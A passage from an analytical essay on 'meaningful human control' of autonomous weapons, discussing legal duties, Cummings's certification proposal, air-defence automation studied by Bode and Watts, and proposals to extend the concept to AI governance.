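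One way to judge the dispute is to look for a case that meets the law's requirements but not those of a control standard. Suppose a commander has two kinds of munition, and only one has a recall link. Her duty to choose the means that keeps civilian harm low may already oblige her to use that one. But if her army never bought the kind with a link, recalling the munition is not feasible, so she does not break the law by failing to do it. A legal reviewer would have asked whether the munition was unlawful, but had no duty to ask whether a more controllable one was on sale. A control standard that covered design and purchase would apply to the officers who left out the link, so it would not be redundant.

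The Geneva text of September 2026 is weakest on this point because, as Human Rights Watch noted, it lost its references to design and development. The American charge is true for any state that shares Türkiye's view that the words about control add nothing to existing international humanitarian law.

### Certified performance instead of control

In April 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on an American radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, but the controller talking to the F-15 pilots did not know this. One government investigation found 130 human errors.

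Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who ran the missile and drone simulations, uses this case in her 2019 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. People chose the target and fired, so the attack was under human control in the ordinary sense. But Cummings thinks that asking someone to absorb a large amount of information and make a life-or-death decision in seconds is very far from meaningful control. On the last page, she calls meaningful human control an "illusory concept".

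She proposed certification at two levels. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers would have to prove, through objective and rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies and engages such a target better than people do in similar circumstances. She argued that Tomahawk missiles already met this test for fixed, well-mapped buildings, but that software that learns to recognise objects from examples did not. She showed a system that failed to recognise vehicles such as school buses and fire engines in unusual positions. She would consider armies obliged to use such software if it ever outperformed people, but until then she wanted people to go on identifying moving targets.

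Other writers share her doubt about adding a person as a remedy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns of a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a human and assume that the pair will combine the strengths of both. An essay in *War on the Rocks* argues that some ship-defence systems work better without a person in the loop, and that an illusion of control can distract from real solutions.

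Cummings is right that an army should not prefer a bad human decision to a good automatic one just because a human made it. But "certification" and "control" are partly different names for the same thing. Many defenders of control are asking for her first level, in which a person decides in advance what the weapon may attack and when. The worst mistakes can also happen at that level. In her second case, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates and reviewers had missed the error. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab also seem to have gone where planners sent them. Testing the weapons more thoroughly would not have prevented either attack.

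Even if tests showed that a weapon mistook 1 farm vehicle in 100 for a target and soldiers in the same conditions mistook 4, defenders of human control would still ask who is responsible for the weapon's mistakes. Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva group in March 2026 that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Crootof thinks that control will not close the accountability gap, because international criminal law punishes only wilful acts. She proposes that states compensate victims under a system of "war torts". Cummings would abolish the legal protection that American manufacturers have when their weapons cause accidents on the battlefield.

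Both proposals would give somebody a reason to prevent the one mistake in 100 without requiring a person to supervise each strike. So the argument from responsibility supports human control mainly where a person could have prevented the harm, because adding an operator who could not have prevented it only provides someone to blame.

Test scores cannot resolve concerns about dignity. These concerns are a reason to keep even certified weapons from targeting people, but Cummings's proposal is strongest for weapons that attack radars, where dignity matters least.

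### What air defence has made normal

Militaries may already have given "control" a meaning while diplomats argue about what it should mean. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems and studies four that had shot down friendly aircraft or airliners: the Aegis system on the Vincennes, the Patriot, the Buk that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor that hit a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems.

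Bode and Watts found that several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper gun, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. Operators have gradually gone from directing these systems to watching them. Bode and Watts call this role "minimal but impossibly complex", because operators do almost nothing until the system fails and then have to understand at once what went wrong.

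Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a ballistic missile defence system uses lethal fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. According to Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews, the Army could satisfy the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the control station. Bode and Watts believe that decades of such practice have created an unspoken norm, which could undermine any treaty demanding more human control.

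Their evidence that human control is weak is better than their evidence for the norm. They relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and could not see the rules crews operate under, so they describe the catalogue as indicative. They also chose systems that had failed, and militaries sometimes tighten control after an accident, as the US Air Force did in 2003 when it took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire.

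Later events support part of their fear. In Geneva, Singapore cited air defence when arguing against a requirement that would also have covered many slower weapons, and the Pentagon extended its exemption for defensive weapons to those that protect unmanned vehicles and vessels. In both cases, an arrangement that makes sense for a crew with seconds to respond to an attack influenced the rules for people who may have much longer.

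Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets and what is happening around them, and that they can scrutinise the machine's choices and abort. If these conditions applied to every engagement, a gun that responds in six seconds would fail them, and the strict reading's difficulty would return. A treaty could instead treat the defence of ships and bases against incoming missiles as a narrow exception with its own conditions. The exception would reflect what crews can do in those seconds, and it would make it harder to cite these defences as the model for a drone that searches a town.

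### A framework or a test for each attack

Recent writers have mostly tried to preserve the concept by changing what it applies to. Zamani concludes that it has not yet produced a clear, enforceable standard and may not hold up in real combat. He thinks it works better as a framework for legal reviews, design rules and safeguards before deployment. He compares it with the legal tests for whether a state is responsible for an armed group's conduct, which would be the wrong tests for whether one person helped to commit a crime. One contributor to the 2013 paper apparently came to a similar view, later describing the phrase as meaning processes and rules, not physical control.

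Other writers have applied meaningful human control more widely. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Calvert proposes principles to align the diverging uses of the concept across autonomous systems in general. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), DiNapoli argues that the US Department of Defense should keep meaningful human control of artificial intelligence, including general-purpose AI as well as weapons. In a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Lucy Suchman extends the concept from military operations to democratic governance.

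The wider the concept becomes, the less it helps a commander who has to decide about one launch. Zamani's framework has a related weakness, because everyone at the disused quarry could have followed good procedures without anyone asking whether the place would still be empty at three o'clock. Reviews and design rules can ensure that the commander has a recall link and an honest account of the munition's faults, but she still has to judge the launch, and an investigator can fairly ask how she made that judgment.
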